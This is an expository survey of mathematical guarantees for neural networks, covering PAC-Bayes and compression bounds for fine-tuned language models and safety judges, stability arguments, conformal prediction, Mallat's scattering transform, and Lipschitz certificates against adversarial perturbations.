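This compression bound is a special case of the PAC-Bayes bounds, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Choose a probability distribution P over networks before seeing the data (the prior) and a second distribution Q afterwards (the posterior). The guarantee covers a randomised predictor that draws a new network from Q for every input:

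$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}R(f) \le \mathbb{E}_{Q}\hat R(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), the average of ln(Q(f)/P(f)) over Q, measures how much the posterior Q differs from the prior P. If Q puts all its probability on a single network f and P(f) = 2^{−K(f)}, the divergence is K(f) ln 2, which gives the compression bound again, apart from a small logarithmic term.

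The proof uses an inequality that holds for any function φ of the network:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\,\varphi \le \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln \mathbb{E}_P\, e^{\varphi}.$$

Let φ be n times the divergence between two biased coins with probabilities R̂(f) and R(f). Then φ is at least 2n times the squared gap between these probabilities. For a network fixed in advance, the expected value of e^φ over the draw of the sample is at most 2√n. This expected value is still at most 2√n after averaging over P, because P does not depend on the sample. By Markov's inequality, the average of e^φ over P is at most 2√n/δ with a probability of at least 1 − δ, and solving for the gap gives the bound.

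A spread-out posterior can take fewer bits to describe than a single network because it need not fix the weights precisely. Suppose the prior for one weight is a normal distribution around 0 with standard deviation 1. If the network works equally well when the weight varies around 1 with standard deviation 0.5, the divergence is 0.82, or 1.2 bits instead of 32. Networks at flat minima, where the loss barely changes when the weights do, therefore get better bounds.

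In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this effect to compute a non-vacuous bound for a network with 471,000 parameters, far more than the number of training examples. The network sorted MNIST digits into two groups. They bounded the randomised network's error by 16.1%. Its test error was 3.4%, and the original network's was 1.8%.

### Guarantees for language models

A language model has billions of weights, and describing all of them would take far too many bits. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, describe only what fine-tuning changes. In this kind of training, a program checks each answer, for example by running tests on code, and the algorithm reinforces the answers that pass. Zhu and colleagues start from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters, and fine-tune a teacher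 without limiting its size. They then train a student to imitate the teacher, using only 16 adjustable numbers in each of 249 modules, and round each of the resulting 3,984 numbers to one of five values. The student's changes fit into 3,426 to 7,987 bits, depending on the task.

The bound applies to the student's accuracy, meaning the probability that a randomly sampled answer to a new prompt passes the check. New prompts must come from the same distribution as the training prompts. Sampling the answers adds randomness beyond the choice of prompts, which the proof handles by writing each answer as a fixed function of the prompt, the model and noise drawn independently of the model. For mathematics, with 456,285 prompts and 7,726 bits, the formula gives a margin of 8.6 points. Measuring the training accuracy on only 4,096 of the prompts adds another 2.2 points, for a total of 10.9. For database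 queries, with 2.5 million prompts, the total is 6.0 points.

In all four domains that Zhu and colleagues tried, the student's guaranteed accuracy is 9 to 51 points above the base model's measured accuracy. This is good evidence that fine-tuning taught the student something that carries over to new prompts. The teacher is more accurate but has no such guarantee. The student keeps 84% to 97% of the teacher's performance.

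Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, apply the method to judges, which are models that classify a prompt paired with another model's response as safe or unsafe. They adapt five existing judges, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to four labelled data sets. Their most compact adaptation of a judge with 32 layers has one adjustable number per layer, stored in two bits. All the layers share one 16-bit scale factor, so the adaptation takes 80 bits in total, compared with 576 if each layer had its own factor.

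On BeaverTails, a data set with about 300,000 examples, the bound guarantees that one judge's error is at most 16.9%, close to its test error of 16.2%. On Egida, with only 792 examples, the guarantee for the same base model is 36.0% and the test error is 15.8%. Adapting this judge in the standard way lowers the test error on BeaverTails to 14.1%, but such adaptations take between 0.8 and 28 million bits there, so the bound is vacuous. Lamb and colleagues also bound the Brier loss, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label (0 or 1), which matters when a system blocks responses above a chosen probability.

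Both guarantees for the judges apply to pairs of prompts and responses from one fixed source. Any change to the model that writes the responses, its settings, its system prompt or the mix of prompts means computing the bound again. An error here means disagreement with the labels in the data set, so any mistakes in the labels become part of the standard used to assess the judges.

Pretraining offers no such shortcut, because the model starts from random weights and has to learn everything from the data. Even at four bits per weight, the weights take up billions of bits. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore encodes the training process instead of the weights. At each step, a student model generates candidate batches of text from its own predictions, using random numbers that anyone can reproduce from a known seed. A teacher model, which trains on real text, selects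 one candidate so that the selected batches have the same distribution as the teacher's own output. The student then trains on the selected batch. Anyone who has the list of selected candidates can repeat the training and obtain the same student. Each entry in the list takes roughly as many bits as the divergence between teacher and student at that step, which is small because the student follows the teacher closely. The length of the code does not depend directly on the number of parameters.

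For models trained on 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a common ratio, the code takes about one bit per parameter. The quantity bounded is the student's average cross-entropy per token, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token, with slightly smoothed predictions. This is at most the training loss plus

$$C\ln V + (\Sigma + \sqrt2)\sqrt C ,$$

where V is the number of possible tokens, Σ depends on how much the loss varies, and C is roughly the code length times ln 2 divided by the number of training tokens. At one bit per parameter, C is about 0.035. With V = 50,257, the terms without Σ add 0.64 to the loss, compared with 2.0 at four bits per parameter, while uniform guessing has a loss of 10.8. In their experiments the code length per parameter fell as the models grew, so the bound became tighter. Among models with the same loss, the larger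 ones also had the shorter codes, which helps explain how adding parameters can improve generalisation.

Qiu and colleagues calculate the length of the code without producing it, because selecting the candidates would take time exponential in the divergence. The guarantee applies to the distilled student, not the teacher, and to data from the same source as the training data. That source is the FineWeb collection of web pages or, in a second experiment, the pixels of small images. A low cross-entropy means the student predicts similar web text well, but it does not limit how often the student writes something false or harmful.

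| Kind of model | Network covered | Loss | New cases come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | compressed student, not its teacher | failed check on a sampled answer | the training prompts' distribution |
| Safety judge | judge with a compressed adaptation | wrong label, or Brier loss | one fixed source of prompts and responses |
| Pretrained model | distilled student, not its teacher | cross-entropy per token | the source of the training text or images |

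### A flawed bound for unmodified networks

Certifying a network exactly as trained would be more useful. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, claim to do this for 30 image classifiers trained on the 1.28 million images of ImageNet. They divide the input space into 200 regions and calculate a margin from the number of training images in each. With their best choice of regions, the bounds on the classification error range from 30.0% to 45.7%. The lowest bound is for a large vision transformer with a test error of 20.3%.

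The bound cannot be right, because it fails on random labels. Its margin is the same for every classifier, 26.5 points with the best regions. When Zhang and colleagues gave the ImageNet images random labels, their network still reached about 95% accuracy on the training set. The bound implies an error of at most about 31% on new images, but with 1,000 classes the true error is 99.9%.

The proof fails where it fixes the trained network and then treats the training examples in each region as independent random draws. Once the network is known, the examples are no longer independent random draws, because training fitted the network to them. The figures that Than and Phan report are therefore not guarantees, even though they lie above the test errors.

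### Replacing one training example

Algorithmic stability avoids counting networks or bits. Let S be the training sample, and let S′ be the same sample with one example, z, replaced by a fresh one. Since z played no part in training on S′, the loss of $f_{S'}$ at z equals the risk on average. The loss of $f_S$ at z equals the empirical risk on average. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(f_S) - \hat R(f_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_{S'}, z) - \ell(f_S, z)\big].$$

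If replacing one example hardly changes the trained network, the expected gap is small, however many parameters the network has. In 2002 Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff proved that if such a replacement never changes the loss at any point by more than β, the expected gap is at most β. They also proved a version of this bound that holds with high probability. For linear models with a penalty of strength λ on the squared weights, β is of order 1/(λn).

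An algorithm that fits random labels cannot satisfy this stability condition with a small β. With ten classes, $f_S$ is right at z because z is in its training set, while $f_{S'}$, trained without z, is right only a tenth of the time, so the expected difference in their errors at z is 0.9. A stability bound for networks that can fit random labels therefore needs an assumption about the data.

ReLU networks that fit the data exactly with the smallest weights illustrate this. For one input and one hidden layer, the smallest weights correspond to the least total bending, as the previous section explained. Joining neighbouring data points with straight lines is one such fit, apart from the correction for steep ends. Suppose the labels are exact values of a target with Lipschitz constant K′ at n random points between 0 and 1. Removing a point changes the fit only between its two neighbours, which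 are on average 2/(n + 1) apart. The straight line that then joins them differs from the target by at most K′/2 times the distance between them. The expected mean absolute error is therefore at most about K′/n, or 0.002 for the tent with 1,000 examples.

If the labels contain noise with variance σ², the fit still passes through every noisy training point. As the sample grows, its mean-square error on new noisy examples approaches 5σ²/3, compared with σ² for the best possible predictor and zero on the training data.

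With several inputs or more layers, replacing one example can change the fit far from that example, and there is no such simple calculation. Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Yoram Singer proved in 2016 that stochastic gradient descent is stable if it takes few enough steps. But for non-convex losses, their bound requires step sizes that shrink in proportion to 1/t, where t is the step number. This is much faster than in ordinary training.

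### Compared with a plain test

To certify a particular network, testing it on held-out data usually gives a tighter guarantee than any of these bounds. Zhu and colleagues' theorem for independent data gives a margin of 2.4 points for 4,096 fresh prompts with 64 answers each, compared with 10.9 points from the compression bound for mathematics. Setting aside 10,000 prompts would use about 2% of the training data.

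The gap is smaller when labels are scarce, but a held-out test still gives the tighter guarantee. Holding out 200 of Egida's 792 examples gives a margin of 8.7 points. If the judge again made errors on 15.8% of them, the upper bound on its error would be about 24.5% instead of 36.0%, although training on fewer examples might make the judge slightly worse. A test also applies to the original network rather than a compressed version.

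Hoeffding's inequality gives a wider margin than necessary when the test error is small, because small error rates fluctuate less than large ones. For an observed error of 5% on 10,000 examples, an inequality based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two Bernoulli distributions reduces the margin from 1.2 percentage points to 0.55. If the network makes no errors on those examples, its risk is at most 0.03%. These figures hold only if nobody used the test examples to choose the network. An engineer who picks the best of 1,000 networks on the same 10,000 examples has to apply the union bound, which raises the Hoeffding margin to 2.2 points.

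Lamb and colleagues give two reasons for still using a training-based bound. First, all the labelled data can go into training, which matters only if holding out examples would noticeably harm the network. Second, the bound relates generalisation to a property of the network, whereas a test gives a thousand-bit adaptation and a million-bit adaptation the same guarantee if their test errors are equal. This is a good reason to study such bounds as explanations, since they suggest which features of a network or training method help it generalise. But equal guarantees for equal test errors are no drawback for someone deciding whether to use a particular judge.

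### Conformal prediction

An average error rate does not show how far to trust a particular answer. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began to develop in the 1990s, works with any trained network and replaces its single answer with a set of possible answers. It uses a score s(x, y) that is large when the answer y is implausible for the input x, such as one minus the probability that the network gives to y. The method computes this score for n fresh examples with their correct answers and sorts the scores in increasing order. The threshold q is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For a new input x, the method returns every y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

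If the new example comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, ignoring ties. The set therefore contains the correct answer with probability at least 1 − α. With 999 examples and α = 0.1, q is the 900th smallest score and the coverage is at least 90%. This guarantee requires no assumption about the network or the shape of the distribution, but a poor network produces large sets.

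The 90% is an average over inputs. Suppose the set contains the right diagnosis 99% of the time for the nine patients in ten who are easy cases, but only 9% of the time for the rest. The average is exactly 90%. A hospital can calibrate separately for groups it knows in advance if it has enough examples of each, but it cannot do this for every single input. Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman proved in 2014 that, for numerical answers and continuous inputs, a method that guarantees coverage at each input without assumptions about the distribution must return sets of infinite expected size.

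The tent with its narrow spike is an extreme case. If the score is the error |Φ(x) − y|, the 900th smallest of 999 scores is practically certain to be zero, because the network is exact on 99.8% of inputs. The method then returns the single value Φ(x), which is correct for 99.8% of inputs, well above the guaranteed 90%, but always wrong at x = 0.3.

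## Stability proved from wavelets and fixed filters

The bounds in the last section concern the average error, whereas stability theorems limit how far the output moves when the input changes. A convolutional network, the standard design for images, applies the same small filters at every position. Stability is easier to prove when these filters are known in advance than when they are trained, so Mallat (2011), in *Group Invariant Scattering*, kept the network's layout but replaced the trained filters with wavelets.

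Mallat's network, the scattering transform, turns a signal f, such as a sound or an image, into a list of features without any training. A separate classifier, which does need training, then uses those features. Mallat wanted similar signals to have similar features, and he wanted the features to stay the same when the signal shifts. He also wanted them to change only slightly under a small deformation, such as when a word is spoken a little more slowly or a digit is written at a slant. A deformation replaces f(x) by f(x − τ(x)), where τ(x) is the displacement at x. The average of the whole signal would meet all these requirements but keep almost no information, so the difficulty is to keep the fine detail while staying stable.

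### Stretching a signal by one per cent

The absolute value of the Fourier transform, or Fourier modulus, is an obvious candidate, since a shift changes only the phases of the waves in a signal and not their strengths. Mallat's counterexample is a short burst of a wave,

$$f(x) = e^{i\xi x}\,e^{-x^2/2},$$

whose Fourier modulus is a bump of width about 1 centred at the frequency ξ. Stretching the signal by 1% moves the bump to 0.99ξ. When ξ = 10, the bump moves by 0.1 and still overlaps almost entirely with its old position. When ξ = 1,000, it moves by 10, and the overlap is practically zero. The same slight stretch can therefore change the Fourier modulus completely if the frequency is high enough.

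Wavelets avoid this because they group frequencies into bands that widen in proportion to their frequency. As an example, let the j-th filter pass frequencies ω between 2^{j−1} and 2^{j+1} with strength cos(½π log₂(ω/2^j)). Every frequency then lies in two neighbouring bands, and the squares of the two strengths add up to 1. A stretch of 1% moves a frequency by the same small fraction of its band, wherever the band is. The table gives the change in each representation as a percentage of the signal's norm ‖f‖, the square root of its energy ∫|f(x)|² dx:

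| Frequency ξ | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the Fourier modulus | 7% | 67% | 142% |
| Change in the moduli of the filtered signals | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

### Filter, take the modulus, average, repeat

The transform first convolves the signal with each wavelet $\psi_\lambda$, sliding the wavelet along the signal and taking a weighted sum at every position. The label $\lambda$ gives the wavelet's scale and, for images, its orientation. A smooth window $\phi_J$ of width about $2^J$ collects the low frequencies that the wavelets leave out. As in the example, the squared strengths of all the filters sum to 1 at every frequency, so filtering preserves the signal's energy.

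The filtered signal still shifts when f shifts. Its average does not, but that average is always zero because wavelets oscillate around zero. Mallat notes that every other shift-invariant linear operation on the filtered signal also gives zero, so the next step has to be nonlinear. A step that commutes with deformations and never increases distances must act on each value separately. He chose the modulus, |f ∗ $\psi_\lambda$|, which discards the rapid oscillation and keeps its slowly varying envelope. For two tones of frequency 1,000 and 1,010 in the same band, the envelope rises and falls at the difference frequency, 10.

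The window $\phi_J$ then averages the envelope, and the result hardly changes under shifts much smaller than 2^J. Unfortunately the averaging also removes the beat at frequency 10 if the window is long. The transform therefore applies all the wavelets again, this time to the envelope, and takes the modulus and the average as before. The second layer detects the beat, and a third layer picks up what the second average loses. An output at the second layer has the form

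$$\big|\,|f * \psi_{\lambda_1}| * \psi_{\lambda_2}\big| * \phi_J .$$

In principle the repetition never ends, but the modulus moves energy towards lower frequencies, so most combinations of wavelets contribute almost nothing. For a single sharp pulse and one common type of wavelet, Mallat found more than 99.5% of the energy in combinations where each wavelet has a lower frequency than the one before. Most implementations stop after two layers.

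### Distances never grow

Write S_J f for the complete list of outputs. The first guarantee is that, for any two signals of finite energy,

$$\|S_J f - S_J h\| \le \|f - h\| .$$

The proof proceeds layer by layer. Filtering is linear and preserves energy, so it also preserves the distance between two signals. The modulus cannot increase the distance, because | |a| − |b| | ≤ |a − b| for any two numbers a and b. The squared distance between two inputs to a layer is therefore at least the squared distance between the layer's outputs plus the squared distance between the signals it passes on. Summing these inequalities over all layers gives the result.

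So the Lipschitz constant is at most 1 at any depth, whereas the product of spectral norms discussed in the first section can grow exponentially with the number of layers. *Geometric Scattering on Measure Spaces* (2022) proves the same inequality for signals on much more general domains than the line or the plane.

A network that always returned zero would also satisfy the inequality. Mallat rules out this trivial kind of stability by proving that, for suitable wavelets, the features have the same norm as the signal. But different signals can have the same features. For example, if f has no low frequencies, f and −f have the same scattering features because the modulus removes the sign, so no classifier could tell them apart from those features.

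### The deformation bound

Noise of norm 0.01 moves the features by at most 0.01. A deformation is harder to control, because even a tiny displacement can change a rapidly oscillating signal a great deal. Mallat's main theorem, as Nicola and Trapasso (2022), in *Stability of the Scattering Transform for Deformations with Minimal Regularity*, state it, says that if the gradient of τ is at most ½ everywhere, the features of the deformed signal $f_\tau$ satisfy

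$$\|S_J f_\tau - S_J f\| \le C\Big(2^{-J}\|\tau\| + \max\Big\{\log\frac{\|\Delta\tau\|}{\|D\tau\|},\,1\Big\}\|D\tau\| + \|D^2\tau\|\Big)\,E(f).$$

Here ‖τ‖ is the largest displacement, ‖Dτ‖ the largest gradient and ‖D²τ‖ the largest second derivative. ‖Δτ‖ is the largest difference between the displacements of any two points. The factor E(f) depends only on the signal and the filters, and C is a constant.

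Suppose we stretch a 1,000-sample recording by 1% from its left end and the window is 256 samples wide. The largest displacement is 10 samples, so the first term is 10/256, or about 0.04. The gradient is 0.01 and the logarithm of 10/0.01 is 6.9, so the second term is about 0.07. The third term is negligible if the displacement levels off gradually beyond the ends of the recording. A rigid shift by 10 samples has no gradient and leaves only the first term, which falls to about 0.01 when the window is four times as wide.

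A wide window therefore makes the features insensitive to shifts well below its width, while a distortion always adds at least an amount proportional to its gradient to the bound. The signal's frequency does not appear in the bracket. Wiatowski and Bölcskei (2015), in *A Mathematical Theory of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Feature Extraction*, quote another version of the theorem, with J in place of the logarithm, and point out that this version's bound becomes infinite as the window grows to make the features fully invariant. They also correct the condition on the gradient in d dimensions from ½ to 1/(2d). Neither version gives a value for C, so the theorem shows how the change in the features scales but does not certify its size for a given recording.

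Mallat assumed that the deformation has two derivatives, but Nicola and Trapasso prove that slightly more than one is enough. The gradient's graph can be as jagged as that of |x|^α for any α > 0, and a measure of this jaggedness then replaces the second derivative. A small displacement alone is not enough. Squeezing both a fixed signal and a fixed deformation by a factor of 2^n makes the displacement 2^n times smaller but leaves the size of the gradient unchanged. For a suitable signal and deformation, the change in the features then stays above a fixed positive amount for every n. The case of exactly one derivative remains open. Nicola and Trapasso expect the displacement and gradient terms alone to be enough there, but they can prove this only up to a factor that grows slowly with the signal's highest frequency.

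### Energy that stays in the layers

The factor E(f) in the bound adds up what travels through the network. If $W_n$ is the energy that enters layer n + 1, then

$$E(f) = \sqrt{W_0} + \sqrt{W_1} + \sqrt{W_2} + \cdots, \qquad W_0 = \|f\|^2 .$$

If each layer passes on a quarter of the energy it receives, the square root of $W_n$ halves at each layer and E(f) = 2‖f‖. If $W_n$ falls only like 1/n², the square roots fall like 1/n and their sum is infinite. All the energy would still eventually reach the output, but the deformation bound would be infinite and so give no guarantee. How quickly the energy reaches the output also determines how much information is lost by stopping after two layers.

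In numerical tests on images and sounds, Mallat saw the energy decay exponentially. Irène Waldspurger later proved this for one-dimensional signals with some smoothness. Führ and Getter (2024), in *Energy Propagation in Scattering Convolution Networks Can Be Arbitrarily Slow*, proved that exponential decay fails in general. For any rate of decay, however slow, every signal has signals arbitrarily close to it whose energy decays even more slowly. They construct such signals by adding infinitely many pieces in almost separate frequency ranges. Consequently, signals with infinite E(f) also lie arbitrarily close to every signal.

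This is less of a problem for recorded data. Führ and Getter also prove that E(f) is finite when the strength of high frequencies falls off slightly faster than a certain power of the logarithm, provided each wavelet covers a limited band. Any signal with a highest frequency meets this condition, and digital recordings are normally modelled as having one. But to use the theorem, one must know that the signal itself meets the condition, not just that it is close to a well-behaved signal, however small the difference.

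### Other filters, and pooling

Practical networks use many other filters and activations. They also use pooling, which combines neighbouring values or keeps only some of them. Wiatowski and Bölcskei allow all of these to differ from layer to layer, with the exception of max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood. Let $B_n$ be the largest sum of squared filter strengths at any frequency in layer n, and let $L_n$ and $R_n$ be the Lipschitz constants of its activation and its pooling. They require

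$$\max\{B_n,\; B_n L_n^2 R_n^2\} \le 1 \quad\text{in every layer.}$$

Under this condition, distances still never grow. Shifts affect the features less with depth if every layer compresses the signal by a pooling factor. With a factor of 2, the bound on the effect of a shift is 1,024 times smaller after ten layers. Without pooling, the features move with the signal at any depth. Wiatowski and Bölcskei note that some tasks need this, such as locating the eyes and mouth in a photograph.

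The deformation bound loses most of its content in the generalisation. For signals with no frequency above R, it becomes

$$\|\Phi(f_\tau) - \Phi(f)\| \le C\,R\,\|\tau\|\,\|f\| .$$

The proof first shows that the signal changes by at most this much, then uses the fact that Φ does not increase distances. The same bound therefore holds for any map with Lipschitz constant 1, including one that returns its input unchanged. The bound depends on the displacement instead of its gradient, so it does not distinguish shifts from distortions. For the burst of frequency 1,000 and a displacement of 0.01, the product R‖τ‖ is 10, although the features of two signals with norm 1 can never be more than 2 apart. Wiatowski and Bölcskei acknowledge that the bound is void for signals with large bandwidth, which include most natural images.

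The same method gives bounds for images with sharp edges. Moving an edge by a distance t changes the image on a strip of width t, so the norm of the change is of order √t. Reducing the displacement a hundredfold therefore tightens the bound only tenfold.

### Why thin filters are less stable

It was long unclear whether filters other than wavelets could have a deformation bound that uses their structure. Getter and Trapasso settle the question for a large family of two-dimensional filters in *The Stability Landscape in Wave-Packet Scattering* (2026). At frequency 2^j, each filter covers a patch of the frequency plane whose narrow side is about 2^{βj}, with β between 0 and 1. Wavelets have β = 1, shearlets (the elongated building blocks from the second section) have β = ½, and Gabor filters, which have the same width at all frequencies, have β = 0.

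A deformation with gradient ε moves a frequency of 2^j by about ε2^j. To push it out of its patch therefore takes a gradient of about 2^{−(1−β)j}:

| Filters | β | Gradient at frequency 2^10 | Gradient at frequency 2^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelets | 1 | order 1 | order 1 |
| Shearlets | ½ | 3% | 0.1% |
| Gabor filters | 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

For every β < 1, Getter and Trapasso construct norm-1 signals and ever smaller smooth deformations of them that change the first layer's features by at least a fixed amount. This instability already arises in the linear filtering step, so changing the activation or using fewer layers would not help.

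Stability returns if the high frequencies of f are weak enough, meaning that f has 1 − β derivatives with finite energy. A fractional derivative of order s multiplies the strength of each frequency by the frequency to the power s. Under this condition, the change in the features is at most a constant times ‖τ‖ + ‖Dτ‖. For less smooth signals, no bound proportional to the size of the deformation can hold. For shearlets the threshold is half a derivative. An image with a jump along an edge has any number of derivatives below ½ but not ½ itself, so the theorem does not cover the images that shearlets were designed for.

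The thin shape that lets shearlets approximate edges efficiently also makes their features less stable. The energy in the layers decays exponentially on every signal for suitable Gabor filters, but it can decay arbitrarily slowly for wavelets.

### Signals on graphs

Many data sets consist of a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by weighted edges, and a signal, which assigns one number to each node. The numbers might be activity levels in a network of brain regions or opinions in a social network. Graphs have no equivalent of a shift, and the graph itself usually varies, for instance from one person's brain to another's. In *Diffusion Scattering Transforms on Graphs*, Gama, Ribeiro and Bruna (2018) therefore ask how much the features change when the edges change and the signal stays the same.

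Their wavelets come from diffusion, in which a matrix T replaces the value at each node with a mixture of its own value and those of its neighbours. Applying T repeatedly smooths the signal. The difference between a lightly and a more heavily smoothed version, $T^{2^{j-1}} - T^{2^j}$, isolates the detail at one scale. A modulus, an average over the graph, and repetition follow as before. The distance d between two graphs is the largest effect, on a signal of norm 1, of replacing one graph's T with the other's, after relabelling the nodes to make that effect as small as possible.

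Let μ be the second-largest eigenvalue of T, which for simplicity is the same for both graphs. It is close to 1 if the graph has parts that exchange little. After k layers, the features of a signal of norm 1 differ by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2d}{1-\mu}} + c_\mu\,k\,d,$$

where $c_\mu$ grows rapidly as μ approaches 1. With μ = 0.5 and d = 0.01 the first term is 0.2. With μ = 0.99 it is 1.4, and the second term makes the whole bound vacuous. The number of nodes does not appear, but in regular graphs, such as a long ring, μ approaches 1 as nodes are added. Because of the square root, this guarantee is also weaker for small changes than one proportional to d, which was the original goal.

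In an experiment with random graphs of 200 nodes, the features did become less stable as μ approached 1, though they lost less stability with depth than the bound allows. Gama and colleagues also tried to recognise Jane Austen's prose from networks of 188 function words. The error of the scattering features fell steadily as more texts went into the network, while the error of two linear methods fluctuated.

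Trained graph networks often use spectral filters. The eigenvectors of a matrix called the graph Laplacian act as waves, with the eigenvalues as their frequencies, and a filter multiplies each wave by a number. Kutyniok (2024), in *Reliable AI*, explains why the way these numbers are specified matters. Suppose a filter keeps the fifth eigenvector and deletes the sixth, and their eigenvalues are 1.00 and 1.01. A tiny change to one edge can swap their order, and the filter then keeps what it used to delete. If the filter is instead a smooth function of the eigenvalue, both waves receive nearly the same factor before and after the swap. Ron Levie, Elvin Isufi and Kutyniok proved in 2019 that using a smooth function removes the instability.

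A filter of this kind can also be applied to a different graph. Two graphs may represent the same phenomenon, as when two sets of sensors measure temperature on the same surface. Levie, Kutyniok and others showed in 2021 that the difference between a network's effects on the two graphs is at most the corresponding difference for the Laplacians plus an error from sampling the underlying space. Unlike Mallat's theorem, this result covers filters learned in training. Kutyniok regards this transferability as a special case of generalisation, to graphs outside the training set. It implies only that the network behaves similarly on both graphs, so a network that is wrong on one is likely to be wrong on the other.

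### Scattering networks in use

Fixed filters were competitive when the method was new. In *Classification with Invariant Scattering Representations* (2011), Bruna and Mallat reported the best results of the time on handwritten digits with small training sets and on photographs of textures. They claimed similar results on both in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* (2012), a few months before AlexNet made trained networks dominant in image recognition. The method suits textures because its second layer can distinguish patterns with identical Fourier spectra.

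Führ and Getter write that scattering networks still perform comparably to other leading models, but they give no figures. Gama and colleagues expect trained graph networks to do better wherever there are enough labelled examples. Researchers now use scattering in quantum chemistry, cosmology, audio source separation and the detection of retinal disease in medical scans, often as a preprocessing step for another model. These uses fit that expectation, since labelled data can be scarce in such fields and the relevant symmetries are known, which leaves less to gain from learning the filters.

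### What carries over to trained networks

The theory gives a reason for the main parts of a convolutional network. Filters of many widths keep high frequencies stable, the nonlinearity turns oscillations into a signal that averaging does not cancel, and further layers recover the information that averaging removes. Nicola and Trapasso say that Mallat's requirements essentially force such a layered design. This does not show that good classification requires the design, and vision transformers, which are built differently, also classify images well.

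Trained networks also differ from the ones in the theorems. In a scattering network every path through the layers stays separate, while a trained layer adds the outputs of many filters before passing them on. Training can also produce thin filters, for which the 2026 results show that stability depends on the signal. For trained graph networks, Gama and colleagues prove a bound, but it contains the square of a product over the layers. With five layers and weight matrices of norm 1, that square is 3^10, or about 59,000.

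Wiatowski and Bölcskei's results cover learned filters that meet the condition on $B_n$, and they say that rescaling the filters is enough to meet it. But rescaling can leave the network's answers just as sensitive to perturbations. If $B_n = 100$ in each of five layers, with ReLU activations and no biases, dividing every filter by 10 satisfies the condition and divides the final features by 100,000. The network no longer increases distances between inputs, but the features of a cat and a dog are also 100,000 times closer together. The classifier has to magnify them again, so a perturbation that changed its answer before the rescaling still changes it afterwards. Whether a trained network is stable therefore depends on how its Lipschitz constant compares with the margin between classes, and checking this requires examining its actual weights.

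## Certificates that a small change of input cannot change the output

Image classifiers are often less stable than their accuracy suggests. In 2013, Battista Biggio's group and Christian Szegedy's group independently searched for the smallest change to an input that would alter a classifier's answer. For deep image classifiers, the change was often too small to see. Szegedy's group called the altered images adversarial examples. A small change chosen to cause an error is called an adversarial perturbation. Researchers have since found inaudible perturbations that fool audio models and perturbations that shift the boxes an object detector draws.

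Even a linear score can be sensitive to tiny changes in its input. Suppose a colour picture has 3,072 values between 0 and 1 (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and the score multiplies each value by +0.1 or −0.1 and adds the results. Changing one value by 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale, moves the score by 0.0004. If every value changes by one step in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 1.2. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move the score by about 0.02. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) observes that adversarial perturbations take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance.

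The standard defence is adversarial training. For each training example, an attack algorithm searches for a damaging perturbation, and the network trains on the perturbed example. This usually helps, but the attack may miss the worst perturbation, so resisting the attack does not prove that the network resists other perturbations. Many published defences failed when someone tried a stronger attack. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation below a stated size changes the network's output.

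### From a margin to a radius

In the first section, a device accepted an input when the tent's output exceeded ½. Dividing the output's distance from ½ by the Lipschitz constant gave a distance the input could safely move. With several classes, the network returns a vector F(x) of scores and predicts the class y with the highest score. Let m be the margin between that score and the second-highest score, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of F in Euclidean distance.

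A perturbation δ changes the scores by a vector Δ of length at most L|δ|. For another class j to catch up, $\Delta_j - \Delta_y$ must be at least m. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the difference between two coordinates of a vector is at most √2 times its length. Hence

$$m \le \Delta_j - \Delta_y \le \sqrt2\,|\Delta| \le \sqrt2\,L\,|\delta| ,$$

and the prediction cannot change as long as |δ| is less than m/(√2 L). If F is 1-Lipschitz, the certified radius is m/√2. With scores of 3.0, 2.2 and 0.5, for example, the margin is 0.8 and the radius 0.57. The worst case is a perturbation that lowers the top score by 0.4 and raises the second by 0.4.

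If a limit L on how fast the network's scores can change is known, computing the certified radius takes a single run of the network. This radius is usually smaller than the true distance to the nearest input with a different answer, because the scores rarely change as fast as L allows. A wrong answer can also have a valid certificate, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size.

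### Why multiplying layer norms fails

The easiest upper bound on L is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. For ten layers of norm 2, the product is 1,024, so a margin of 1 certifies a radius of only 0.0007.

The true Lipschitz constant may be far smaller than the product of the layers' norms. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse. Each has norm 2, but together they leave every vector unchanged, so five such pairs have a Lipschitz constant of 1, while the product of their norms is 1024. The product is exact only when each layer stretches most in the direction that the previous layers have stretched most. Kevin Scaman and Aladin Virmaux proved in 2018 that computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist.

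Careless constants loosen the bound further. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) points out that earlier work gave the sigmoid, a common S-shaped activation, a Lipschitz constant of 1, although its steepest slope is ¼. Over ten layers, this mistake makes the bound about a million times too large.

Orthogonal matrices avoid the problem. A square matrix W is orthogonal if $W^\top W = I$, and then

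$$|W(x-x')|^2 = (x-x')^\top W^\top W\,(x-x') = |x-x'|^2 .$$

Such a layer doesn't stretch any direction, so the product for the linear layers is exactly 1 at any depth. It also doesn't shrink any direction, which matters because layers that shrink distances also reduce the margins.

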